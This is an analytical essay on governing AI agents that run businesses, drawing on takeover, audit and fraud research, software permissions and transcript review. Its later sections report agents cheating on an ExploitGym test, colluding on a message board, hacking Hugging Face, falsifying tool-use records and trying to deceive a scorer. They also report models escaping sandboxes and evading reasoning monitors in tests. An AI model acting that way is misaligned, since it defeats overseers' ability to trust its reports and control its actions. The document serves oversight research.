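Activist hedge funds offer another way round the small shareholder's problem. A fund buys a stake large enough to make a campaign worthwhile, then presses for changes in strategy, management or payouts. Alon Brav and colleagues reported in 2008 that US activist funds got at least part of what they asked for in about two thirds of cases. They also reported that share prices rose by around 7 per cent more than expected when the funds announced their involvement.

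Investors may have been too optimistic, so it matters whether the companies themselves improved. In US census records, a typical target's plants became more productive in the three years after a fund intervened, especially when the fund had challenged the business strategy. Plants that the targets sold also improved under their new owners. Employees' hours fell and their wages stagnated, roughly the reverse of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found when managers were protected. But funds choose their targets, and some of these companies might have recovered anyway.

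Other shareholders still free-ride on a fund's work. *Activism and Takeovers* describes two versions of the problem. Dispersed shareholders won't share the cost of a campaign, and they won't sell to a bidder for less than the improved value. In the example of the 1,000-share company, a fund that held 80 shares and raised the value of each share from $10 to $15 would gain $400 of the $5,000 total improvement, so it would rationally abandon any campaign that cost more than $400.

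### Finding an outside valuation for an agent

If an imitated agent ran a listed company, an outsider could still buy the company and replace the agent. But a division has no share price of its own, and nobody can buy control of it unless the company agrees to sell. So the owner of an agent that runs only a division needs another source of outside opinion on whether a different agent would do better.

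An owner who rents the agent has a stronger form of exit than a shareholder, who has to find a buyer. The owner can stop paying, and the supplier loses the income. This gives the supplier a reason to offer better agents, though the lost income may not matter to the agent itself. An agent can also make it harder for the owner to leave by keeping the division's knowledge and business contacts to itself.

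A rival supplier could act as the bidder. Suppose a division earns $10 million a year, and the rival guarantees $12 million if its own agent takes over, with the rival paying any shortfall. The guarantee puts the rival's money at risk, so the owner has more reason to believe the offer than to believe a sales pitch. But the rival has to value the division from records that the current agent largely wrote. It might also meet the guarantee by neglecting maintenance, which would leave the owner with larger repair bills later.

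### Competition between imitations of different people

The owner could also compare imitations of different people directly by giving them the same kind of work, then move authority to whichever does better. This requires agents that imitate different people, as does the auction that Carlier and Davidson suggest.

An owner who replaces one agent with another avoids the free-rider problem, because the owner doesn't have to buy anyone's shares and so nobody can hold out for a higher price. If a company with many shareholders runs the contest, the company pays for it, so the shareholders split the cost. The owner also doesn't have to pay a 40 per cent premium, which makes it worthwhile to act on much smaller differences in performance.

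Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that after states passed business combination laws, operating performance fell in industries with little competition but did not fall significantly in competitive ones. This is indirect evidence that competition for customers can partly replace the threat of a takeover in disciplining managers. But the study relies on laws whose use as evidence Karpoff and Wittry dispute, and competition between companies differs from competition between agents inside a company.

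A fair contest between two agents is hard to set up, even if both get the same file, because only one can sign a particular contract or close a particular plant. The owner could let a challenger write down what it would have done at each decision, but would then have to guess how those choices would have turned out. Giving each agent authority over similar branches produces real results, though luck and differences between the branches also affect them.

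Suppose each branch's monthly profit varies by about $10,000 around its average for reasons unrelated to management, and one agent is truly better by $2,000 a month. With n branch-months for each agent, the standard error of the difference between them is

10,000 × √(2/n)

To make the $2,000 difference twice the standard error, the owner needs 200 branch-months for each agent. With one branch each, that would take almost 17 years. Fifty copies of each agent, each running one branch, would produce the same number in four months. But this calculation assumes that the results are independent. If all 50 copies of one manager bet on a rising oil price, the owner has seen the result of only one bet and may promote that manager for being lucky.

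The contest also measures only what the owner scores. An agent can make suppliers deal only with it, collect passwords it doesn't need and route every decision through itself without lowering its score, and some of this may raise profits. Moving authority to the winner would therefore reward empire-building. A raider who cares only about the share price would also miss this behavior as long as profits stayed high.

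Charging the agents for the resources they control would help. Suppose one agent earns 12 using resources worth 100, and another earns 10 using resources worth 70. The first earns more, but after a 10 per cent charge on resources, it scores 2 and the second scores 3. However, the owner can only charge for resources they know about, so the charge would miss an agent's influence over its colleagues.

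Swapping the agents between branches could reveal some of the rest. If one branch collapses whenever its usual agent leaves, while other branches cope well, that agent may have made itself indispensable. It may also have been very good at its job, so the owner would need to find out why the branch collapsed.

The owner should shift authority gradually and keep a credible challenger at work, because an agent with no rival can relax or begin to entrench itself. The owner also shouldn't let the leading agent write the rules for the next contest, just as Greyhound's executives shouldn't have drafted Arizona's takeover law.

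A contest between today's language-model agents would be a poor substitute. Two agents that run on the same model may share its faults even if they are instructed to act as different executives. Agents from different developers may have learned from much of the same text, and none of them is a faithful copy of a particular manager.

### Who votes, and what they read

A sole owner can decide when to move authority from one agent to another, but in a company with many shareholders, the shareholders or their board would have to choose. Votes should depend on how much money a voter has at stake, as they usually do now, and the agents themselves shouldn't vote. If each copy had one vote, an agent that could copy itself could create its own majority.

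Employees would know more than most shareholders about how an agent behaves from day to day, which is a reason to consult them. But if Bertrand and Mullainathan are right that protected managers pay higher wages, employees may prefer a lenient agent to a good one. The person the agent imitates also has relevant knowledge, since she knows her own bad habits, but she would have a conflict of interest if she earned a fee for every copy in use.

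The agent is likely to write much of the information that voters depend on. Human managers already draft the reports that shareholders read, but they normally send everyone the same one. An imitated agent could write to 10,000 shareholders separately, stressing dividends to one and long-term growth to another. Each letter could be accurate, and no reader would notice that the promises were incompatible. Shareholders also won't spend a day checking if a better decision would gain them only $100.

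The company could require the current agent to publish everything it sends to any voter, and let the challenger publish a reply based on the same records. A challenger that stands to gain authority has good reason to read those records closely, but equally good reason to exaggerate what it finds. Voters could compare the two accounts without reading all the evidence. However, if the current agent can alter the records, the challenger's reply will repeat any errors the agent introduces.

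## Audits and internal controls

Directors, voters and rival bidders depend on a company's records, most of which managers produce. Companies therefore hire auditors to check the records. They also set up internal controls, which are rules that apply before or during a transaction and limit what a manager can do without someone else's agreement.

### How an audit works

An auditor of a company's accounts begins with a risk assessment. She looks for places where the accounts could be badly wrong, either because a figure is hard to estimate or because someone would gain from changing it. If the chief executive's bonus depends on this year's sales, for example, she looks closely at sales booked in the last week of December. She also decides how large an error must be to affect a reader's decisions, and spends little time on anything smaller.

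She usually can't check every transaction, so she tests a sample. If a share f of the records is false and she picks n of them at random, the chance that her sample contains at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Random sampling is good at finding widespread errors but poor at finding a single theft. If 5 per cent of the records are false, a random sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one record in a thousand is false, the same sample has a 6 per cent chance, and an auditor would need to sample almost 3,000 records to get back to 95 per cent.

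Auditors can improve their odds of catching a theft by sampling dollars instead of records. Suppose a company pays out $10 million and the auditor examines the payment containing every 200,000th dollar. She will see every payment of $200,000 or more, and a $10,000 payment has a 5 per cent chance of selection. If a thief splits $200,000 into 20 scattered payments of $10,000, there is still about a 64 per cent chance that she will examine at least one of them.

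A false record in the sample may still look genuine, so the auditor checks the company's records against outside evidence. She asks the bank to confirm the balance, asks customers what they owe, and counts the stock in the warehouse. If these tests expose half of the false payments she examines, a single false payment of $10,000 has a 2.5 per cent chance of discovery. The sanction would then have to be more than 40 times the gain to meet the deterrence condition.

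At the end of the audit, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to matter to a reader. Auditors describe their confidence as "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. A review, which is cheaper and consists mostly of questions and comparisons, provides "limited assurance".

A clean audit opinion doesn't mean the managers spent the money well. If a chief executive buys a company that brings her shareholders no benefit and records the price correctly, the auditor has no grounds to object. Accounting rules may later force her firm to write down the purchase, which at least lets shareholders see the waste. But an audit is a much better check on theft and false reporting than on empire-building.

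### Internal controls

Internal controls can restrict empire-building directly. A manager who needs approval for anything above $50,000 can't buy a company on her own. Access rights determine which accounts, buildings and computer systems she can use. A reconciliation compares two records of the same thing, such as the ledger and the bank statement, and someone has to explain any difference before the next payment goes out. Companies also divide the steps of a transaction between employees, so that whoever approves a supplier doesn't also pay it. Larger companies have an internal audit department to check that people follow these rules.

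Internal controls work only if people are willing to apply them. An employee in the payments office may refuse an irregular request from a colleague but approve the same request from the head of the division.

### How fraud comes to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about people who steal from or deceive their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

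| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43 per cent | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15 per cent | 12 months |
| Management review | 13 per cent | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3 per cent | 7 months |
| External audit | 2 per cent | 18 months |

Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 per cent and vendors 11 per cent. External auditors examined the accounts of 83 per cent of the victim organisations but were the first to find the fraud in only 2 per cent of cases. The median loss in those cases was more than three times that of the whole sample.

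Respondents blamed a third of the frauds mainly on missing controls and another 19 per cent on someone overriding existing controls. Among the frauds that came to light, those by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000 and lasted 23 months before detection, compared with $50,000 and 8 months for those by ordinary employees. Organisations dismissed 75 per cent of the employees but only 52 per cent of the owners and executives, and they gave 12 per cent of the owners and executives no punishment.

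All these figures cover only detected frauds. ACFE also asked each respondent for the largest case they had investigated, and accepted only completed investigations in which the respondent was reasonably sure who was responsible, so the sample probably contains too few small frauds. If organisations detected 300 out of 1,000 frauds, and 43 per cent of those detections came from tips, then tips would have exposed only 129 frauds, or about 13 per cent of the total. The 12-month median also leaves out frauds that are still running.

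External audits may also do more good than the 2 per cent suggests. Only 2 per cent of the respondents were external auditors, compared with 22 per cent who were internal auditors, so the survey may have missed some of the frauds that external auditors found. The data also leave out frauds that people didn't commit because they feared an audit. The deterrence condition depends on the probability of detection that a dishonest manager faces, which we can't get from ACFE's figures.

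The same caution applies to ACFE's comparisons between organisations. Frauds at those that carried out surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000 and a median duration of 8 months, against $149,000 and 16 months at the others. Surprise audits may explain the difference, but organisations that use them are probably also better run in other ways. An organisation that catches more small frauds will also report smaller losses, even if its large frauds go undetected.

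### Who pays the auditor

Better evidence about auditors comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, the state's High Court began requiring heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. Under safeguards that seemed strict, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

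Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They assigned about half of the plants to it at random and changed four things:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
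- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of readings for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, were above the legal limit. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59 per cent were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would make a plant appear compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

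The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution when the central fund paid them, so the improvement didn't come simply from honest auditors joining the new system. Plants under the new system also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. Plant operators had reason to worry about an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

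Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed, though non-experimental evidence suggests that pay for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes support each other, because repeat measurements give an auditor little reason to be honest if plants keep hiring lenient auditors, and a plant can bribe even a randomly chosen auditor if nobody checks the results. The experiment shows that auditors who falsify reports for a client can report much more honestly when the client no longer chooses or pays them and someone checks their work, but it doesn't show that changing who pays them would have been enough.

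An imitated agent that runs a division should not choose the division's auditor or pay the auditor from its own budget. The agent's supplier shouldn't provide the audit, because the supplier would lose sales if the result were bad. The owner can pick an auditor at random from an approved list, pay from central funds and have someone else repeat some of the work. If that person repeats a random 20 per cent of the tests, and the auditor has falsified ten, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will be repeated.

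The owner could also test the auditor with planted errors. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An owner with electronic records could insert a false invoice at almost no cost, if someone removes it before anyone pays it.

### Permissions built into software

When the manager is software, the owner can build many of the controls into the programs the manager uses to act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this for agents that use language models. A surrounding program called the harness turns the model's output into actions, and it can hold an action until a person approves it. Additional software, called the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools and services.

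An imitated agent, whether an emulation or a learned imitation, would have to act through a similar software harness. If the harness rejects any commitment above $50,000, the agent can't sign a contract for $60,000 and explain itself afterwards, or get an exception through intimidation. It might still persuade a human administrator to raise the limit, so the owner should require a second person to approve any change to the agent's permissions and keep a record of each one.

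Software applies a rule exactly as written, so a careless rule can be abused. If the only limit is $10,000 per payment, an agent can send a supplier $190,000 in 20 payments of $9,500. If there are 400 copies of an agent and each may spend $10,000 a day, together they can spend $4 million a day. The owner should cap total payments to each supplier and total spending by all the copies, as well as the size of each payment.

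Permissions are especially useful against an empire-builder, because they let an owner limit the agent's processor time, the systems it can open and the number of copies it can start. The agent may still accumulate power through a series of reasonable requests, each for access to one more database. Permissions that expire at the end of a task would help, since the agent would have to justify them again.

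These controls depend on the restrictions holding. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed test environments and entered other organisations' real systems. These were language-model agents working on cybersecurity tasks, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether a copied manager would try the same thing. But they show that skilled software can get past restrictions its owner believed were secure.

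Imitated agents also don't take holidays, which removes an opportunity to catch fraud. When an employee is away, her stand-in may notice a supplier that nobody has heard of. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) found that 27 per cent of defrauded organisations required job rotation or holidays, and that frauds there lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 12 months elsewhere. An owner could get the same benefit by pausing the agent without warning and giving its work to someone else for two weeks.

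### Evidence the agent did not produce

Because the agent acts only through the harness, the harness can log everything it does. This makes some traditional methods of hiding fraud much harder. Culprits deleted or omitted transactions in the accounting system in 12 per cent of ACFE's cases, and deleted or withheld electronic files in 17 per cent. An agent that couldn't write to the log could do neither without leaving a trace.

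Forgery was more common than deletion. Culprits created false physical documents in 39 per cent of cases and false electronic ones in 28 per cent. A complete log offers less protection against forgery than against deletion, because it can show that the agent received an invoice without showing that the supplier exists. Suppose the log contains a matching order for 500 pumps, delivery note and payment of $100,000. If the agent wrote the delivery note itself or had an accomplice send it, the match is little evidence that the pumps arrived.

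The auditor needs evidence that didn't pass through the agent. If the agent reports buying pumps, for example, she should get the bank statement directly from the bank, find the supplier's telephone number in a public register instead of the agent's address book, and have someone count the pumps. She should also give less weight to consistency between documents than she would with a human suspect. People who forge documents by hand make mistakes that auditors can find, whereas software could produce hundreds of matching documents in an hour. An agent with free access to the internet could also set up a website and an email account for a false supplier and use them to answer the auditor's questions.

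An owner might be able to have every log entry read, which would make sampling the log unnecessary. Auditors would still need to sample outside evidence, because each confirmation takes up a bank's or supplier's time. The agent must not be able to predict which items they will sample. An emulation of an experienced manager would remember, for example, that her auditors never looked at payments below $5,000.

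Copies share the original's flaws, so an auditor who finds false expenses at one branch should look for them at every other branch run by a copy of the same person. A clean result at one branch is less informative, because that copy may have had no opportunity to cheat.

An imitated agent has fewer human colleagues who could report it, so tips from outside the company matter more. Customers and vendors supplied almost a third of the tips in ACFE's study. They need a way to reach someone other than the agent, because an agent that answers the complaints mailbox would receive any reports of its own fraud.

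### Auditing the company behind the agent

An audit of an agent checks what it did with its owner's money and access. The owner is the likely victim of any misconduct, and so has good reason to want an accurate report. An audit of an AI developer checks whether the company properly tests its systems, secures them and reports problems. Many of the people at risk are outside the company, and the company may prefer a favourable report, much as Gujarat's factories did. The two audits can also reach different results, because a developer could follow all its safety procedures and still supply an agent that steals from its owner.

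Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that laws in California and New York generally rely on developers' own disclosures, while the Illinois law adds independent verification. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), a developer of the most advanced models that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance annually. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, so no audits have yet taken place under it.

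The law also requires large developers to write and publish their own framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An auditor may therefore have to judge a company partly against its own rules. The developer also hires the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system, so the audit's reliability depends heavily on how strictly Illinois interprets "independent".

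The law caps civil penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a developer could save $5 million by ignoring a requirement, ignoring it would be cheaper than complying, even if the developer were certain to be caught and fined the maximum. Compliance would then depend on customers, investors and the public reacting to what the auditors found.

Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

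Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, the team has six members, who can't see user data, legal information or details of the models' architecture. METR will publish its conclusions, and Anthropic can ask it to remove information in certain predefined categories but can't stop it from publishing.

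Anthropic also chose the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator and pays it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. This appears to conflict with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. That would remove the financial conflict, but an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's permission for access and may hesitate to publish findings that could end the arrangement.

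OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, and Mowshowitz found that claim plausible.

Evaluators also need the company's staff to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of them said colleagues were now afraid to speak to outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

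## Reading the full transcript

An auditor of human managers works mostly from documents written for others to read. Minutes record what a board decided and leave out most of what the directors said. Emails contain what a manager was willing to put in writing, and accounts list the transactions she made, not the ones she considered and dropped. If she spent a weekend planning how to take over a colleague's warehouse, there may be no record of it.

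An imitated agent that can act only through its owner's software has no private time. The owner can keep a transcript of everything the agent received and did, including drafts it deleted, files it opened but never used, and requests the software refused. The refused requests may be the most useful part for detecting empire-building, and they would not appear in the accounts. One request for access to the payroll database could be a mistake, but forty requests in a year for systems unrelated to the division's work look more like a plan.

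### What the record would hold

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, describes a transcript as a log of the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and what the tools returned. A tool call is a request to the harness, for example to run a program or open a file. Many current language models write out their reasoning, which developers call a chain of thought, before they act. A company's files contain no comparable record. But the chain of thought is text that the model produced, and it may leave out some of what led to the action.

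An emulation's transcript would have the same inputs and actions, but no written reasoning unless somebody asked for it. The owner could instead record the state of every simulated neuron. At four bytes for each of 86 billion neurons, a single snapshot would take up 344 gigabytes. The harder problem is that nobody knows how to turn a list of neural states into a statement such as "she means to hide this payment". Researchers could ask the emulation to tell some truths and some lies, then look for patterns that distinguish them. But a lie told on request may look different from one told to keep a job, so a method that passed every test might still fail on the second kind. If the owner asked the emulation to think aloud, it would guard its words, as a person does when she knows the board is listening.

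A model trained on the manager's emails has little basis for imitating her private reasoning, because the emails record her conclusions but rarely how she reached them. Its developer could still train it to reason in writing, as developers do with today's models, but that reasoning would come as much from the training as from her.

### From log to finding

Before reviewing an agent's actions, its owner has to decide what to record. The log has to cover every way the agent can act or communicate, with the time of each action, and the agent must not be able to write to it. An owner who logs emails and payments but not comments in shared files will miss any conversation agents hold there.

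The reviewer then checks that the record is complete and that nobody has altered it. Software can attach a short code to each entry, calculated from that entry and all the earlier ones, so that changing an old entry makes every later code wrong. An entry that was false when the system recorded it will still have a valid code, so the reviewer also has to check the payments in the transcript against the bank's own records.

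The remaining steps are searching the record, having AI reviewers summarise it, and having people check the results. The UK AI Security Institute took these steps on a fairly small scale with transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests. Nine language models each attempted 71 tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many over 10,000 words long.

Staff first read a sample of failed attempts and noticed that some models refused to do the work. They then looked at simple measurements such as length, and found that about 30 per cent of one model's transcripts ran to around 800 messages. In those transcripts, 95 per cent of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". A keyword search confirmed the problem. The model's test score had counted all these refusals as failures, so it was a poor measure of what the model could have done if it had tried. An owner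 could likewise mistake unwillingness for inability in an agent whose division misses its targets, and only the transcript would show the difference.

The institute also had a second language model check individual messages for a given statement, such as a claim that the task was impossible. This worked better than giving the model whole transcripts, but a model that sees one message at a time can't detect a plan spread over fifty. Staff only spot-checked the results. Checking 90 long transcripts for one statement cost about £30, so checking all 6,390 would have cost up to about £2,100.

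AI reviewers both miss misconduct and raise false alarms, and the false alarms can overwhelm the human checkers when misconduct is rare. Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain serious misconduct. A reviewer that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others will flag 90 transcripts that contain serious misconduct and 1,998 that don't. Only about 4 per cent of the flags will be correct. The reviewer will also miss ten cases among the almost 98,000 transcripts it clears. People reading those at random would probably have to read thousands to find one.

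### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the incident and, in unusual detail, the difficulty of reviewing transcripts on this scale.

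The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed that other agents were using the same internal software store, and began leaving each other messages there.

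About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct proof for any task. They held back from relying on this method because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. Hundreds of them began working on ways to deceive this scorer. Some hoped private data at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 of the 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent took part.

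The agents feared a scorer that would check their transcripts. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had no such scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the proof they already had.

The agents thought detection was likely, yet they kept cheating and put their effort into fooling the check. The deterrence condition suggests they did so because S was zero. An agent with an impossible task would fail whether it was honest or the scorer caught it cheating, so no value of p could have deterred it. A copied manager would usually have more to lose, but one who expects dismissal for missing a target is in much the same position as these agents.

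OpenAI largely determined the scope of the investigation. It agreed on seven questions with the investigators: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation.

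The investigators took no fee, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting decisions.

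Getting a nearly complete record took three visits. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. These contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Some were already in the first set, so the total was about 1,300.

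To test whether this was enough, Wijk and colleagues had AI reviewers take 100 random messages from the board and search the transcripts for the action that had written each one. The reviewers found the action for 93 messages and the likely agent for another six. The investigators concluded that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the margin of error runs from roughly 86 to 97 per cent, but an earlier version of the test had shown how incomplete the first set was. An owner could routinely run the same check by taking messages that suppliers received from an agent and looking for each one in the agent's transcript.

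In the larger set, the investigators also found falsified records of tool use in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the falsifications they found were small-scale. An earlier automated search for deception had missed them, and there may be subtler ones that nobody has noticed. The agents also tried to edit or delete logs, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts through a separate system, and the investigators found no past entry that an agent had changed.

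Even the separate system had gaps. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its working environment had restarted, and none gave the time of individual actions. The investigators estimated those times from moments when an agent had happened to check the time. When they tested this method on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Such errors matter when trying to establish which of two agents had an idea first.

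### How reliable the AI reviewers were

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person would have needed about 65 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. These agents searched the whole set for twelve kinds of behaviour and rated the examples they found. Other agents read the highest-rated examples and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports, and the investigators checked what they could. Model use cost roughly $300 per transcript, including the work on the message board.

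The AI reviewers made errors that the humans did not catch for some time. The AI reviewers wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had sent Hugging Face a harmful software change with a misleading description. A second reviewer suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the message board had approved the change and the agent might have thought the owner had too. But the board consisted of other agents engaged in the same misconduct, so its approval did not authorise the change.

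GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so its reviews might have favoured agents like itself, though the investigators noticed no specific case of lying.

The human investigators also misread things. The word PHASEONE, which appeared all over the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one organising much of the work, but until their third visit the investigators thought it referred to a stage of some project. They were also short of time. For three of the twelve searches, including one for attempts to evade security checks, they could read and use little of the resulting analysis of the full set.

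Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the AI reviewers' errors, but that without those reviewers a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. Both claims seem right, and together they suggest that owners should use AI reviewers but measure how often they fail. Owners could measure this with planted errors, which can also test human auditors. If an owner inserts 50 false payments into copies of some transcripts and the reviewer reports 40 of them, it catches about 80 per cent of payments falsified in that way. The result would be much weaker evidence of how well the reviewer catches a scheme that nobody had thought to insert.

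People can check a summary faster if the reviewer has to cite the exact passage behind each claim. They should also read the surrounding messages, because a reviewer that has misunderstood an agent's purpose tends to choose passages that fit the misunderstanding.

### Written reasoning as evidence

The agents' actions alone would have shown that they attacked Hugging Face, but their written reasoning also showed that many of them knew they were going beyond their task. One wrote that the attack "is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and decided to continue. Investigators usually have to infer this kind of knowledge from a human executive's actions.

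The reasoning also helped explain why agents joined. AI reviewers classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with 97 wanting information about the scorer or access to it and 21 wanting to help fellow agents. Nobody checked these classifications in detail. A search of the whole set found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

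The agents may have been this candid because they did not expect anyone to judge their reasoning. They were very careful about how their actions would look but showed little interest in disguising their thoughts, and one wondered whether the thoughts were logged. An agent that knows its board reads its thoughts has more reason to be careful. The searches also found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans. Few agents may have considered it, or some may have done so without writing it down.

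Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. One way to test this is to add something that affects the answer and see whether the reasoning shows its influence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such tests on Astra, which OpenAI released in September. In one set of health questions that involved a patient's opinion, the added material shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. An imitated manager could likewise approve a contract because it gave her more control, but justify the decision with two sensible paragraphs about cost.

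A company that reads reasoning in order to catch misconduct also needs to know how often this works. OpenAI calls this monitorability and measures it with a score that combines two rates:

score = share of misbehaving runs that the monitor catches × share of innocent runs that it clears

A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nobody.

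When the monitor read only the reasoning, Astra generally scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. When it wrote at length, the gap mostly closed, though not in every test. When the monitor read only the actions, Astra scored higher, but not always because it behaved more openly. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra was worse at hiding them.

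OpenAI also tested how well the models could control their reasoning on request, for example by writing it in alternating capitals and small letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5. Another instruction was to think about anything except the question, and Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk before answering correctly. The question was about a historical fact, which a model can recall without working anything out, but a reviewer who relied on the reasoning would have learned nothing about how Astra reached its answer.

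OpenAI then told the models to carry out sabotage during an ordinary coding task and hide it from the monitors. Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that saw only a model's reasoning, but it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that also saw its actions. However, the monitoring system OpenAI uses did not always give the sabotage a high enough priority to page the security team. Astra could also mislead a monitor that saw everything, in one case by presenting the sabotage as a permitted test. An auditor should therefore read reasoning and actions together, and check any claim of permission with whoever is supposed to have given it.

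These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI considers Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor, and found no evidence that it can hide reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning. But it also reports that Astra can do many more such tasks than earlier models could, which makes this limit less reassuring. The title of another paper, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), states a further objection.

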